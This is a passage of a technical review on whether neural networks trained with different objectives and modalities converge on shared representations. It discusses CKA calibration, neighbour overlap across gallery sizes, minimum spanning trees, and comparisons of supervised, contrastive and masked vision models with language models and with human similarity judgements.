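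Changing only the temperature also changed which inputs were neighbours. In theory, lowering the temperature only rescales the squared distances, so the neighbours should stay the same. But in all 64 pairs of InfoNCE runs at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.5, the two runs disagreed on neighbours more than runs at the same temperature did. The variation was spread over roughly 68 directions at 0.2, 28 at 0.5 and 12 under the spectral loss. Shi and colleagues suggest that the spectral loss may behave like InfoNCE at a temperature of about 1, but they present this as one of two open explanations. They also say there is still no theory in which the objective changes which inputs count as related.

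### Next-token prediction

An exact identity relates contrastive learning to some joint-embedding methods, and a one-way bound relates it to masked image prediction. None of the works cited here proves that next-token prediction has the same optimum as any of these three. Next-token prediction shares the softmax formula with BERT and InfoNCE, but linear identifiability also requires the models to make the same predictions.

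Linear identifiability implies a link between BERT and GPT in one narrow case, when the only gap in BERT's text is the last word and the two models therefore have the same task. A perfect BERT and a perfect GPT with vectors of the same size would then give the same probabilities, as long as the texts were cut off at arbitrary points, so that the cutoff gave no clue to the missing word. Under the diversity condition, BERT's vector at the gap would be a linear map of GPT's vector for the preceding words.

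The theorem covers very little of what researchers compare. When they average BERT's vectors over a whole text, most of those vectors belong to visible words, but the masked loss depends only on predictions at the hidden positions. The theorem therefore doesn't constrain the visible words' vectors, and it can't show whether the two models' averages should match.

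## How strong the agreement is once chance and scale are accounted for

The theorems do not settle whether different objectives have the same optimum, so the case for convergence depends on measured similarity. Huh and colleagues reported the best-known measurement, a neighbour overlap of 0.16 between a language model and a vision model on 1,024 captioned images, compared with about 0.01 by chance.

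Chance can't explain a score of 0.16. Gröger and colleagues derive how much the number of shared neighbours varies by chance for a single input. If the 1,024 inputs contributed independently, chance scores would vary around 0.01 with a standard deviation of about 0.001, which would put 0.16 about 150 standard deviations above the chance average. So the two models have something in common, but how much is harder to say, and several groups disputed it in 2026.

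### Why larger models look more alike

Gröger and colleagues began with CKA, which compares two models' full tables of pairwise similarities between inputs. Its chance level depends on a model's width, the number of entries in its vectors. If two models assign random, unrelated vectors to the same inputs, and the vectors have far more entries than there are inputs, any two vectors within a model are almost perpendicular. In both models, each input is then similar to itself and hardly anything else, so the two tables match closely even though the models are unrelated.

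For independent random vectors with $d_X$ and $d_Y$ entries of variance 1, Gröger and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\left\lVert \tfrac{1}{n-1}X^\top Y\right\rVert_F^2 = \frac{d_X d_Y}{n-1}$$

where $X$ and $Y$ are the centred tables for $n$ inputs. Up to a constant factor, the left side is the numerator of CKA, so the numerator doesn't vanish for unrelated models. After division by the denominator, two models of equal width $d$ have a chance CKA of about $d/(n+d)$. With 1,024 inputs, this is 0.11 for vectors of 128 entries, 0.5 for 1,024 entries and 0.89 for 8,192, the width of the largest LLaMA model. Real models concentrate their variation in fewer directions, which lowers the chance level but doesn't remove it.

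Width also inflates CKA between models that share some signal. If half the variance of each vector comes from a signal common to both models and half from noise specific to each model, the true CKA is 0.25, but with a fixed number of inputs the measured CKA approaches 1 as the vectors get longer. Neighbour overlap doesn't have this problem, because its chance level is $k/(n-1)$ at any width.

Depth also inflates the scores. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two models correspond, so researchers usually report the highest score over all pairs of layers. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 pairs, and two with 40 layers give 1,600. If the scores varied independently around the chance level with a bell-shaped distribution, the highest of 144 would lie about 2.6 standard deviations above it and the highest of 1,600 about 3.4. Adjacent layers resemble each other, so the real effect is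 smaller, but comparing more pairs still tends to give a higher maximum. Larger models are usually both wider and deeper, so both width and depth can raise their raw scores.

### Shuffling the pairs

Calibration estimates the chance level from the data. Gröger and colleagues assign each caption to a random image, recompute the score, and repeat this many times (200 in their simulations). They put the shuffled scores in order together with the real one and take as threshold $c$ the value that at most 5% of them exceed. The calibrated score is

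$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-c}{1-c},\,0\right)$$

A raw score at or below the threshold becomes 0, and a perfect score stays 1. A CKA of 0.55 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.10. A neighbour overlap of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.013 becomes 0.15, so calibration barely changes it.

If researchers report the highest score over all layers, they have to run the same search on shuffled data. Gröger and colleagues apply one shuffle to all layers of a model, compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the maximum. In simulations with random, unrelated models, correcting the maximum itself avoided the inflated scores that remained when each layer pair was corrected separately before taking the maximum.

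They then repeated the image-caption experiment with 12 language models and 17 vision models (204 pairs). For each measure, they calculated the correlation between the score and the language model's capability. For CKA, the correlation was 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 after. For a measure based on how closely one model's vectors can be rotated onto the other's, it fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For neighbour overlap, it stayed near 0.85.

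These figures describe trends, and a calibrated CKA can be well above zero for every pair of models without rising with capability. In that case the models agree globally but don't converge. A correlation of 0.45 is also above zero, although Gröger and colleagues find no systematic increase in the calibrated scores with model size.

### The Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis

Gröger and colleagues use these results to propose the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which says that networks trained with different objectives, data and modalities converge only on which inputs are neighbours. They named it after Aristotle because he wrote about relations between things, while Plato's forms suggest one structure that everything matches.

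The evidence for the trend in neighbour overlap is strong in several respects. The measure's chance level is small and doesn't depend on the design of the model. Two other neighbourhood measures also keep their trends, and the conclusion doesn't depend on the 5% threshold. The same pattern appears with video. Calibrated neighbour overlap between language models and the larger VideoMAE models, which learn by masked prediction, rises with the capability of the language model, while calibrated CKA shows no trend.

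Gröger and colleagues also tested whether the models agree on distances between nearby inputs, using a version of CKA that gives weight only to very close pairs. They found no alignment after calibration. So models increasingly agree on which photographs are closest to a given one, but not on how close those photographs are.

Since matching distances imply matching neighbours, Gröger and colleagues call their hypothesis a refinement of the Platonic one. They concede that similarity has no natural scale, so calibration can show that two models are related but not that they have converged. A calibrated score of 0.15 is much closer to the threshold, which marks the absence of any relationship, than to the score for identical representations.

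### Ten neighbours among millions

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that the surviving agreement isn't local. (The colleagues include Efros, who criticised the Wikipedia data in Quanta Magazine.) They kept the 1,024 original images and captions as queries but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections, called galleries. With DINOv2 as the vision model and OpenLLaMA as the language model, the overlap at $k=10$ fell from 0.135 with a gallery of 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. At $k=1$, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

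In a small gallery, two models may pick the same neighbour because nothing better is available. If the gallery holds only one other picture of a car, both models will match a car to it. In a large gallery, the vision model may pick a car in the same pose while the language model picks a caption about the same make, so their choices differ even though both are reasonable. Koepke and colleagues found that when the gallery grew from 1,024 items to a million, the average cosine similarity between a query and its nearest neighbour rose from 0.80 to 0.91 in DINOv2 and from 0.50 to 0.76 in OpenLLaMA.

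A larger gallery also lowers the chance level, to less than one in a million at 15 million items, so an overlap of 0.008 is still far above chance. Koepke and colleagues reply that the hypothesis requires more than a high multiple of chance. Identical representations would agree on neighbours in a gallery of any size.

Choosing the best layers again for each gallery size didn't prevent the drop, nor did using larger models or language models from other families. Captions of about 500 words, written by a Gemini model for a million images, raised the overlap but didn't stop it from falling.

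The overlap was stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the gallery, at $k = n/100$, or the 10,000 nearest items in a gallery of a million. The original experiment compared 10 neighbours out of 1,024, which is also about 1%, so it measured agreement at the same coarse level. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the "local" agreement that survived calibration and the "global" agreement that didn't both reflect the same coarse overlap.

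The trend with capability also depends on this choice. Among a million items, better language models no longer overlapped more with DINOv2 at $k=10$, but they did at $k=n/100$. Koepke and colleagues also tested whether the original trend held for newer language models, using 55 models in total. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, a straight line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' overlap less accurately than their average overlap would have. On two tests closer to next-token prediction, the old trend partly continued. However, they scaled up only the language models, and the fixed vision model may limit how high the overlap can go.

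Neighbour overlap can also fall when the models' geometry has not changed. Koepke and colleagues started with captions that each had 12 generated images and added these images to the gallery one at a time. An image's nearest neighbours soon became the other images of the same caption, while the caption's nearest neighbours were still captions of something else. The overlap at $k=10$ fell from 0.119 to 0.012, but CKA and RSA on the same vectors hardly changed. Koepke and colleagues treat this drop as a defect of the measure, unlike the drop that occurs as the gallery grows.

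### How high a score could go

An image-text score of 0.135 is hard to interpret without a ceiling, which is the score that two good models reach when they receive the same kind of input. The score could be low because images and text differ, or because the measure always gives low scores. At $k=1$, the overlap between two OpenLLaMA models of different sizes stayed between 0.59 and 0.62 at every gallery size up to a million, and the overlap between two sizes of DINOv2 stayed between 0.35 and 0.45. A large gallery therefore doesn't by itself make the score collapse.

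Koepke and colleagues estimated ceilings for the other scores on the ImageNet validation images, with captions written by a Gemini model. RSA was about 0.95 between vision models from the same family and about 0.82 between DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3. Vision-language pairs reached 51–58% of the vision ceiling in RSA but 83–92% in CKA. Longer captions narrowed the gap, but only up to about 100 to 250 words.

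CKA is closer to its ceiling because a few directions dominate it. For DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, Koepke and colleagues reduced each set of vectors to the directions along which it varies most. The top three account for 80% of the weight in CKA. RSA was 0.75 with only those three and 0.55 with all the directions. The other directions help determine each model's own ordering of distances, and RSA between models of the same modality barely fell when they were included, so they aren't noise. The two modalities share the main layout but arrange the rest differently.

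Koepke and colleagues describe this as agreement on coarse structure and disagreement on fine structure, but their results only partly fit that description. When they ranked distances only among images of the same class, which should be the finest comparison, vision-language pairs reached 77–85% of the ceiling. When they averaged the images in each class and compared the averages, RSA was 0.79, against 0.94 for the weakest vision pair. Both results are closer to the ceiling than the 51–58% for all images together. Nearly all image pairs in the all-images comparison come from different classes, so much of the disagreement may be about the distances between individual images of different classes.

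Gröger and colleagues used the original Wikipedia captions, which are often terse. With those captions, even two language models from different families had an RSA of only 0.75, versus 0.92 to 0.99 with the Gemini captions. As the Gemini captions got longer, the calibrated CKA between vision and language models rose from 0.66 to 0.82. So agreement on the overall layout can be substantial after calibration, even though Gröger and colleagues found that it doesn't grow with model size.

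### Links and distances

Unlike neighbour overlap, CKA covers the whole dataset and uses numerical similarities. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* separates these two differences by adding a measure that covers the whole dataset but ignores distances.

That measure uses the minimum spanning tree, the set of $n-1$ links that connects all $n$ items with the smallest total length. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. In the example of six pictures from the first section, both trees link cat to dog, dog to horse, horse to cart, cart to car and car to bus. The horse's move from the animals to the vehicles lowers the models' neighbour overlap to 0.75, but the trees don't record that move, so the tree overlap is 1.

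After calibration, all 204 vision-language pairs had significant overlap on both measures, and both generally rose with model size. To find out whether distances agree too, the paper gives each shared link a weight

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{\lvert \log \tilde d_X - \log \tilde d_Y\rvert}{h}\right)$$

where $\tilde d_X$ and $\tilde d_Y$ are the link's lengths in the two models, each divided by a typical large distance in that model, and $h$ sets the tolerance. If one length is 10% greater than the other, the link counts for 0.91 at $h=1$, for 0.39 at $h=0.1$ and for almost nothing at $h=0.01$.

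At these three tolerances, neighbour overlap kept 85.6%, 39.2% and 5.8% of its unweighted value, and tree overlap kept 83.0%, 34.9% and 5.5%. The scores have to fall as the tolerance shrinks, so the fall alone proves little. If every shared link differed by the same percentage, 85.6% would correspond to a difference of about 17%, which isn't extreme. But near neighbours often lie at similar distances in spaces with many dimensions, so that closeness may not mean much either. The trend with model size also flattened as the tolerance got stricter, at both scales, which is stronger evidence.

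On this account, models converge on which items are linked, both locally and across the whole dataset, but converge much less on the distances between items. This contradicts the Aristotelian hypothesis that convergence is only local, but supports its distinction between neighbours and distances.

Shi and colleagues dispute the claim about the whole dataset. They prove that a minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour if no two distances are equal. In the vision-language pairs they tested, these links made up about 88% of those the two trees shared, so tree overlap mostly measures the same thing as neighbour overlap at $k=1$. The remaining links, which join separate clusters of nearest neighbours, matched more often than chance in at least 93% of pairs. It is unresolved whether they match more often in larger models.

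### Scale and protocol

Shi and colleagues also explain the drop with gallery size in a different way. When $k$ stays at 10 and the gallery grows, the tenth neighbour gets closer, so the score measures agreement at shorter distances. Two street maps that place every café within 50 metres of its true position will agree on the ten nearest cafés in a village, where cafés are far apart. They may disagree in a dense city centre, even though both maps are just as accurate there.

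On photographs from the COCO dataset, the median overlap of vision-language pairs at $k=10$ fell from 0.091 with 256 images to 0.0085 with 16,384. The overlap fell at different rates for different kinds of pairs. The table gives the median slope of the logarithm of the overlap against the logarithm of the number of images, and what that slope implies for ten times as many images.

| Pair of models | Slope | Overlap left after a tenfold increase |
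|---|---|---|
| Two runs of one language model with different random seeds | −0.01 | 98% |
| Two vision models | −0.21 | 62% |
| A vision model and a language model | −0.57 | 27% |
| Unrelated models | −1.00 | 10% |

When $k$ grew in proportion to the gallery, the overlap was nearly stable, as Koepke and colleagues had found, so the two groups agree on most of the facts. Shi and colleagues conclude that scores at different gallery sizes measure different things, and that at least part of the collapse comes from the change in scale. This doesn't restore the stronger claim of convergence, because the models being compared still disagree about which items are nearest, while runs of the same language model keep their overlap at that finer scale.

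Their objection to the calibration result is more damaging. They show that for two fixed representations of $m$ inputs, the average CKA over all shuffles is

$$\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_A\,\mathrm{PR}_B}}{m-1}$$

where PR, the participation ratio, is roughly the number of directions along which a model's vectors vary. With 1,024 inputs, two layers that each vary along 50 directions have a chance level of 0.05, and two that vary along 300 have 0.29. This level differs from layer to layer. If researchers calibrate the maximum over layers, the threshold follows the layer pair with the highest chance level, even if the best raw score came from another pair.

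Suppose a small model has a maximum CKA of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.10, which gives a calibrated score of 0.33. A larger model has a maximum of 0.46, but one of its layers varies along many directions and raises the threshold to 0.25. Its calibrated score is 0.28, so after calibration the larger model seems less similar than the small one. Neighbour overlap avoids such reversals because its chance level is the same for every layer.

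Shi and colleagues tested this with four families of language models. The trend below is the rank correlation between CKA and language-model size, averaged over vision models.

| Family | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Calibration removed or reversed the trend in three families and left it nearly intact in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster than the threshold. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layers in advance, at the middle or the end of each model, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have only three sizes each, so their trends could easily be due to chance. Calibrating each layer pair before taking the maximum also reversed the LLaMA-1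 trend, which Shi and colleagues hadn't expected, so the order of the steps doesn't fully explain the reversal.

Even the way researchers prepare the vectors can decide the result. Huh and colleagues cut off extreme values and then scaled each vector to length 1. For the middle layers of the BLOOMZ models, this gave trends of 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap. When Shi and colleagues only scaled the vectors, the trends became −1.00 and −0.92. Neighbour overlap is robust to width and depth, but its trend in this family reversed when extreme values were kept.

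One possible reconciliation is that vision and language models share the order of distances but not their values, like the two idealised contrastive learners in the previous section. Shi and colleagues tested this on 136 pairs of pretrained models by fitting increasing curves from one model's distances to the other's. The curves typically explained about 0.1% or less of the disagreement beyond what a straight line did. So the models disagree on which pairs of inputs are closer, and no increasing curve can correct that.

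### Same modality, different objectives

Most of these tests compare a language model trained to predict the next token with a model trained on images. The two differ in objective, modality and data, so a low score can't be attributed to any one of these differences. The Aristotelian hypothesis mentions objectives, but the experiments behind it don't test their effect separately.

Koepke and colleagues kept the language model, OpenLLaMA, fixed and replaced the vision model DINOv2 with CLIP and with Pixio, which learned from images alone. The overlap with OpenLLaMA fell in the same way each time as the gallery grew, so the coarse agreement between images and text doesn't depend on a particular vision objective. However, two vision models can each coarsely resemble a language model and still differ from each other.

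Comparing DINOv2 with CLIP tests the effect of the training objective more directly than comparing vision and language models, since DINOv2 and CLIP can be tested on the same images. Koepke and colleagues found less overlap between DINOv2 and CLIP than between two sizes of DINOv2. The overlap between DINOv2 and CLIP fell by at most half as the gallery grew to a million, while the overlap between vision and language models at $k=1$ fell about fiftyfold. DINOv2 and CLIP were also trained on different images, and only CLIP was trained on captions. These differences presumably lower the agreement too, so the objectives may account for only part of the gap.

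The highest scores provide less evidence about agreement across objectives than they appear to. The vision pair with an RSA of 0.82 is DINOv2 and DINOv3, successive versions of one method. The language pairs include only next-token models, so their high scores don't measure whether a masked model would agree with them.

Neighbour overlap between vision models also depends heavily on the test images. When the gallery held one ImageNet photograph per class, pairs of vision models shared 48–68% of their nearest neighbours. With twenty per class, they shared 73–82%, because every model could fill its list of neighbours with pictures of the same kind of object. Pairs from different families and pairs with a small model were at the low end.

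Vision models trained in different ways seem to agree with each other much more than they agree with language models, but less than two versions of one model do. They recognise the same kinds of object, but their agreement weakens when the test requires them to choose among similar pictures. The result least favourable to convergence comes from the CIFAR-5m experiment by Shi and colleagues, in which changing only the contrastive loss more than halved the neighbour overlap.

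## Vision models trained under different objectives

Most of the scores so far come from comparing a mix of finished models. Vision research allows closer comparisons because researchers have trained the same few network designs on the same public photograph collection, ImageNet, under many objectives. ImageNet has labels, so the comparisons also cover supervised training, in which a model learns to predict the category that people gave each picture. Few studies vary only the loss, so the other differences between models limit what each study can show.

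### Labels against contrastive learning

The first comparisons asked whether contrastive training, which uses no labels, leads to the same result as supervised training. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2020), in *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models*, looked at the models' mistakes. They gave distorted photographs to eight contrastive networks, all based on the ResNet-50 design, and to 24 supervised networks of many designs. People had classified the same photographs in an earlier experiment. The measure was error consistency,

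$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of images on which two classifiers are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their errors were independent. Two networks that are each right 80% of the time would coincide on 68% of images by chance (0.8² + 0.2²). If they coincide on 84%, κ is 0.5.

Contrastive and supervised networks agreed with each other as much as networks within either group did, and far more than they agreed with people. People agreed with one another at a mean κ of 0.32. When the noise increased, both kinds of network put nearly every picture in one category. A supervised ResNet-50 chose "knife", and three contrastive networks chose "clock".

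Most contrastive networks also shared the supervised networks' reliance on texture. When an image combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, they usually named the texture. The contrastive method SimCLR chose the texture in 58–61% of decisions, about as often as the supervised networks that relied on texture least, and it handled some kinds of noise better. Geirhos and colleagues did not determine whether its objective or its particular image alterations explained the difference.

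These results compare the networks' classifications, which the contrastive networks could only produce through a linear classifier trained on ImageNet labels. That classifier could be the source of some of the shared errors. Grigg, Busbridge and colleagues (2021) compared the layers themselves in *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?* They trained three ResNet-50s with SimCLR and three with labels, using different random starts within each group. All six networks had the same design and trained on the same CIFAR-10 photographs, but the SimCLR networks saw more strongly altered versions and made 1,300 passes through the data instead of 300.

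A ResNet consists of blocks, each of which computes an update and adds it to what it received:

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + F_l(h_l)$$

Grigg and colleagues calculated CKA separately for the updates $F_l(h_l)$ and the running sums $h_l$. The updates matched only in the very early layers. The sums stayed similar through the middle of the network and then diverged rapidly in the last group of blocks. Sums can match while updates differ if each update is small compared with the sum it is added to.

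To examine the last layers, Grigg and colleagues made two altered versions of every test picture and measured the CKA between the representations of the two versions. In SimCLR, CKA rose with depth, especially in the last layers, so the network was learning to ignore the alterations. Supervised training had no such effect. They also measured how closely each layer's representations matched the class labels. The match rose with depth in both networks, even though SimCLR trains without labels, but it rose much faster in the last blocks of the supervised network.

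Linear probes for the ten classes became more accurate with depth in both networks, even in the last layers, where CKA between the networks fell. The final representations differed in geometry, but the classes were easy to decode linearly from both. Both early studies cover only convolutional networks and contrastive methods, so neither provides evidence about masked prediction.

### Rebuilding pixels against matching copies

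Shekhar and colleagues compared vision transformers of the same size trained on ImageNet. They found that MAE, which is trained by masked prediction, differed from MoCo-V3 and DINO, which are trained to match altered copies of an image. MoCo-V3 and DINO had similar representations at corresponding depths, except in the last three of their 12 blocks. In contrast, the first quarter of MAE resembled the first half of MoCo-V3 and DINO, and the rest of MAE resembled their second half.

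Each block of a transformer has an attention layer, which moves information between patches, and fully connected layers, which process each patch separately. The fully connected layers of MAE and MoCo-V3 were fairly similar. The attention layers and the normalisation layers before them were much less similar, and MoCo-V3's early and middle attention layers resembled none of MAE's. So the two objectives lead networks to differ mostly in how they combine information from different parts of a picture.

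*What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compared contrastive learning with masked image modelling and also found differences in attention. An attention layer has several heads, which can each draw on different patches of the image. According to Shekhar and colleagues' summary, the heads, layers and patches were much alike in contrastive models and more varied in masked models. In their last layers, masked models also drew on a smaller area around each patch than contrastive models did. A simple combination of the two losses gave better results than either loss alone, which suggests that they lead to different representations.

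Shekhar and colleagues also tested whether hiding patches explains why MAE differs from the other models. Masked Siamese Networks (MSN) also hide part of an image, but they learn to match the representation of the masked image to that of another view instead of predicting pixels. MSN's representations were closer to those of MoCo-V3 and DINO than to MAE's, so the prediction target seems to matter more than the masking.

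The same study compared the effects of objective and network design. A convolutional network and a transformer both trained to match copies were consistently more alike than two transformers trained with different objectives. For reconstruction, sharing an objective clearly gave higher similarity only between layers at different depths. At similar depths, a convolutional and a transformer reconstruction model had about the same CKA as two transformers with different objectives. Shekhar and colleagues conclude that the objective matters more than the design. Their copy-matching results support this better than their reconstruction results do.

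They then froze the models and tested what other networks could do with their features. The first two rows below give the accuracy of linear probes on ImageNet. The other rows give average precision (AP), a score out of 100 for finding objects in COCO photographs and placing boxes around them.

| Test on frozen features | DINO | MoCo-V3 | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, last layer only | 77.8% | 76.3% | 67.7% |
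| Classification, all layers | 77.2% | 75.8% | 70.1% |
| Detection, all objects | 30.0 | 28.8 | 30.3 |
| Detection, small objects | 17.6 | 15.5 | 18.7 |
| Detection, large objects | 40.8 | 40.2 | 39.9 |

For detection, the DINO column is for a version trained without the small extra crops that DINO normally uses. Shekhar and colleagues trained this version because ordinary DINO beat MAE at detection and they suspected the crops were the reason.

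Probing all layers reduced the margin by which MAE trailed DINO in classification from 10 points to 7, so some of MAE's class information is in its earlier layers. Using a three-layer probe instead of a one-layer probe raised MAE's accuracy by 1.3 points and the other models' by less than half a point. MAE therefore contains class information that is hard to read from its last layer, but most of the gap remained in both tests. MAE's advantage with small objects fits its loss, which requires detail about exact locations in the image.

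### Whether similarity carries over to other pictures

The results of these comparisons may depend on the test images, since two models might represent dogs similarly but satellite photographs differently. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* tests how much the choice of images matters, using 64 pretrained models and 23 image datasets, including ImageNet and sets of flowers, aircraft and medical scans. Thirty of the models learned from labels, 20 without labels or text, and 14 from image-text pairs.

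For each dataset, the researchers calculated the linear CKA of every pair of models, which gave 2,016 values. They then correlated the values for one dataset with those for another. A high correlation means that pairs that are relatively similar on one dataset are also relatively similar on the other, which the researchers call consistency.

Consistency differs from similarity. Suppose three pairs of models have CKA scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 on pictures of pets, and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on satellite images. The models in each pair are less similar on satellite images, but the correlation between the two sets of scores, which measures consistency, is exactly 1 because every score fell by 0.3. The title's claim that the objective "drives" consistency therefore doesn't mean that models with different objectives have dissimilar representations.

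Across all pairs of datasets, the mean correlation was 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124. It was highest among models trained without labels or text, and these models' similarities to other models were also consistent across datasets. Among pairs trained with the same type of objective, supervised models were the least consistent, but pairs of one supervised and one image-text model were even less so. Image-text models were the most similar to one another. The training objective mattered more than network design or size. Two other measures, a version of CKA that weights close neighbours and a rank-based RSA, gave similar results.

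The researchers suggest that labels and captions teach a model particular categories, and that its representations then transfer poorly to pictures outside those categories. Models trained without labels or text have no such categories to fit. The researchers also offer a less interesting explanation, which is that the models without labels learned from very different tasks. These models include MAE, DINO, SimCLR, and older models that learned to solve jigsaw puzzles or to recognise how far a picture had been rotated.

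Variety alone can raise a correlation. If the similarity of a pair has a stable part with variance $\sigma^2$ across pairs and an independent part with variance $\tau^2$ that changes with the dataset, the expected correlation between two datasets is

$$r = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}$$

With $\tau = 0.1$, a varied group with $\sigma = 0.2$ scores 0.8 and a uniform group with $\sigma = 0.05$ scores 0.2, even though similarities change between datasets by the same amount in both groups. Image-text models may well be the more uniform group, because they learn from closely related losses.

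To control for design and size, the researchers picked six models, a ResNet-50 and a large vision transformer for each kind of training. They measured how consistent each model's similarities were with every group. Similarities with the group trained without labels or text were again the most consistent. Even supervised and image-text models had more consistent similarities with that group than with their own. This check rules out design and size as explanations, but not that group's greater variety.

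It also doesn't control for training data. Only image-text models were trained on the largest datasets, and none of them were trained on ImageNet. Data can matter even when the objective is fixed. In a side experiment with four convolutional designs, supervised models had more consistent similarities when trained on photographs of scenes than when trained on ImageNet.

The grouping limits what we can learn from the study about individual objectives. It puts MAE with the copy-matching models, which Shekhar and colleagues found to be very different from it. It also counts four BEiT models as supervised because they later learned from labels, although BEiT training begins with masked prediction.

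The study also tested Huh and colleagues' claim that strong models have similar representations. On datasets covering a single category, such as flowers or pets, models with similar accuracy had similar representations, and no two accurate models had dissimilar ones. On ImageNet, many pairs of accurate models had dissimilar representations. The researchers think this is because ImageNet's varied pictures and informative backgrounds let models classify images well in several ways. If so, how similar strong models are depends partly on the test images.

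### The same design and the same pictures

Matched sets of models are more useful because the training data are otherwise uncontrolled. Hebart included several such sets in the study of which dimensions reappear across vision models. One set had 25 ResNet-50s trained on the same images for different visual tasks. Another had ten ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet without labels, using different losses. A third had nine vision transformers trained to match altered copies of an image, to match images to text, or to do both.

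Training data explained which dimensions are common no better than the objective did, unlike in the side experiment with scenes. Six models trained on ImageNet-1k had about the same share of common dimensions as six trained on the larger ImageNet-21k, and seven image-text models with the same design but different training data differed little. Counting common dimensions ignores how heavily each model weights them, so models trained under two objectives can share dimensions and still have a low CKA.

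*Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (2026) compares how vision models' representations change from layer to layer. In the convolutional network ConvNeXt, they changed more smoothly after training with DINOv3 or masked reconstruction than after supervised training. These versions of ConvNeXt differ in more than the loss, and the paper leaves open, pending further tests, whether the amount of data or the training loss causes the smoothness.

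### People as a common reference

Researchers can also compare models trained under different objectives by measuring each one against people. Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences*, used 4.7 million judgements in which a person picked the odd one out of three pictures. They used these to estimate how similar people find 1,854 objects, and compared the result with 27 models.

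RSA, computed here as the plain correlation of distances, was about 0.4 for both supervised and contrastive models and about 0.5 for CLIP. It was only about 0.1 for MAE, which is trained by masked reconstruction.

RSA can give a high similarity score to two models that place individual objects differently. Model A in the first section's example placed a cat at 0, a dog at 1, a horse at 3 and three vehicles at 10, 12 and 15. If we swap the cat and the horse in a copy of Model A, the correlation between the original's distances and the copy's is still 0.91, because most of the variation in distance comes from the gap between animals and vehicles.

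Takahashi and colleagues therefore used a method that doesn't know which object is which. It receives the table of human distances $D$ and the table of model distances $D'$, and looks for the assignment $\Gamma$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i,j,k,l}\big(D_{ij}-D'_{kl}\big)^2\,\Gamma_{ik}\Gamma_{jl}$$

where $\Gamma_{ik}$ is the weight with which human object $i$ goes to model object $k$. In the example, the best assignment pairs the cat with the horse, so the method exposes the swap. The matching rate is the share of objects that the method assigns to themselves. A random assignment gets about one of the 1,854 right.

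The best CLIP model matched 26% of the objects, and some supervised models matched about 10%. No model trained without labels or text beat chance. The search doesn't always find the best assignment, and many supervised and CLIP models also scored near chance when the researchers used the assignment with the lowest error. They therefore also report the highest matching rate found during the search. By that measure, most models trained with labels or text reached about 10%, and the best model trained without either reached 1.5%.

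When an assignment only had to match the right one of 20 broad categories, such as animal or furniture, most models trained with labels or text exceeded 40% accuracy. Contrastive models reached about 25% and MAE stayed near the chance level of 15%, again using the most favourable assignments. In a separate clustering test, contrastive models grouped objects into human-like categories about as well as supervised models did.

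ResNets of three depths were trained on ImageNet-1k with either labels or SimCLR, so a difference in datasets can't explain the gap in object matching between the two training methods. CLIP was trained on other datasets, so its lead may come as much from its data as from its loss.

Takahashi and colleagues conclude that a fine-grained match with human representations requires linguistic information, in which they include category labels. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) qualifies this. The study trained a ResNet-50, a ConvNeXt and a vision transformer on ImageNet, keeping the training recipe fixed for each architecture and changing only the number of categories. All three matched human brain activity and similarity judgements at least as well with a few broad categories as with 1,000. The two findings are compatible if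 these alignment scores, like RSA, respond mainly to broad categories.

### One prediction task on four encoders

In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked whether a shared task can make differently pretrained models more similar. They used four frozen image encoders trained in different ways: DINOv2, SigLIP (an image-text model), MAE and a ResNet-18. For each encoder, they trained a six-layer transformer, the predictor, to predict the encoder's vectors for the next video frame from earlier frames and an action. The videos came from five simulated tasks, such as steering a ball through a maze.

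The predictors had the same design and form of loss, but each predicted the vectors of its own encoder. Li and colleagues measured the neighbour overlap between the inner layers of each predictor and those of a reference predictor based on a small DINOv2. After the first pass through the training data, overlap was usually lower than between the encoders. By the tenth pass it had often risen, most clearly for SigLIP and MAE. The predictors didn't become more like their own encoders over that time, so the rise didn't come from recovering similarity already present in the encoders.

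The evidence is limited because the alignment didn't keep growing in longer training, and because a ball in a maze has few properties to represent, which leaves the representations little room to differ. The ResNet predictor stayed far from the others, which Li and colleagues attribute to its design. But it was also the weakest planner on four of the five tasks, so its design may not be the only reason.

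They then tested whether parts of different predictors could work together. They joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another through small trained networks, and used the combined predictor to plan actions. On their own, the DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE versions succeeded in 100%, 100% and 88% of attempts on the maze task, and 90%, 86% and 56% on a harder task called Wall.

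| First three layers | Last three layers | Maze | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 90% | 62% |
| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 76% | 64% |
| DINOv2 | MAE | 84% | 42% |
| SigLIP | MAE | 88% | 50% |
| MAE | DINOv2 | 74% | 2% |
| MAE | SigLIP | 72% | 0% |

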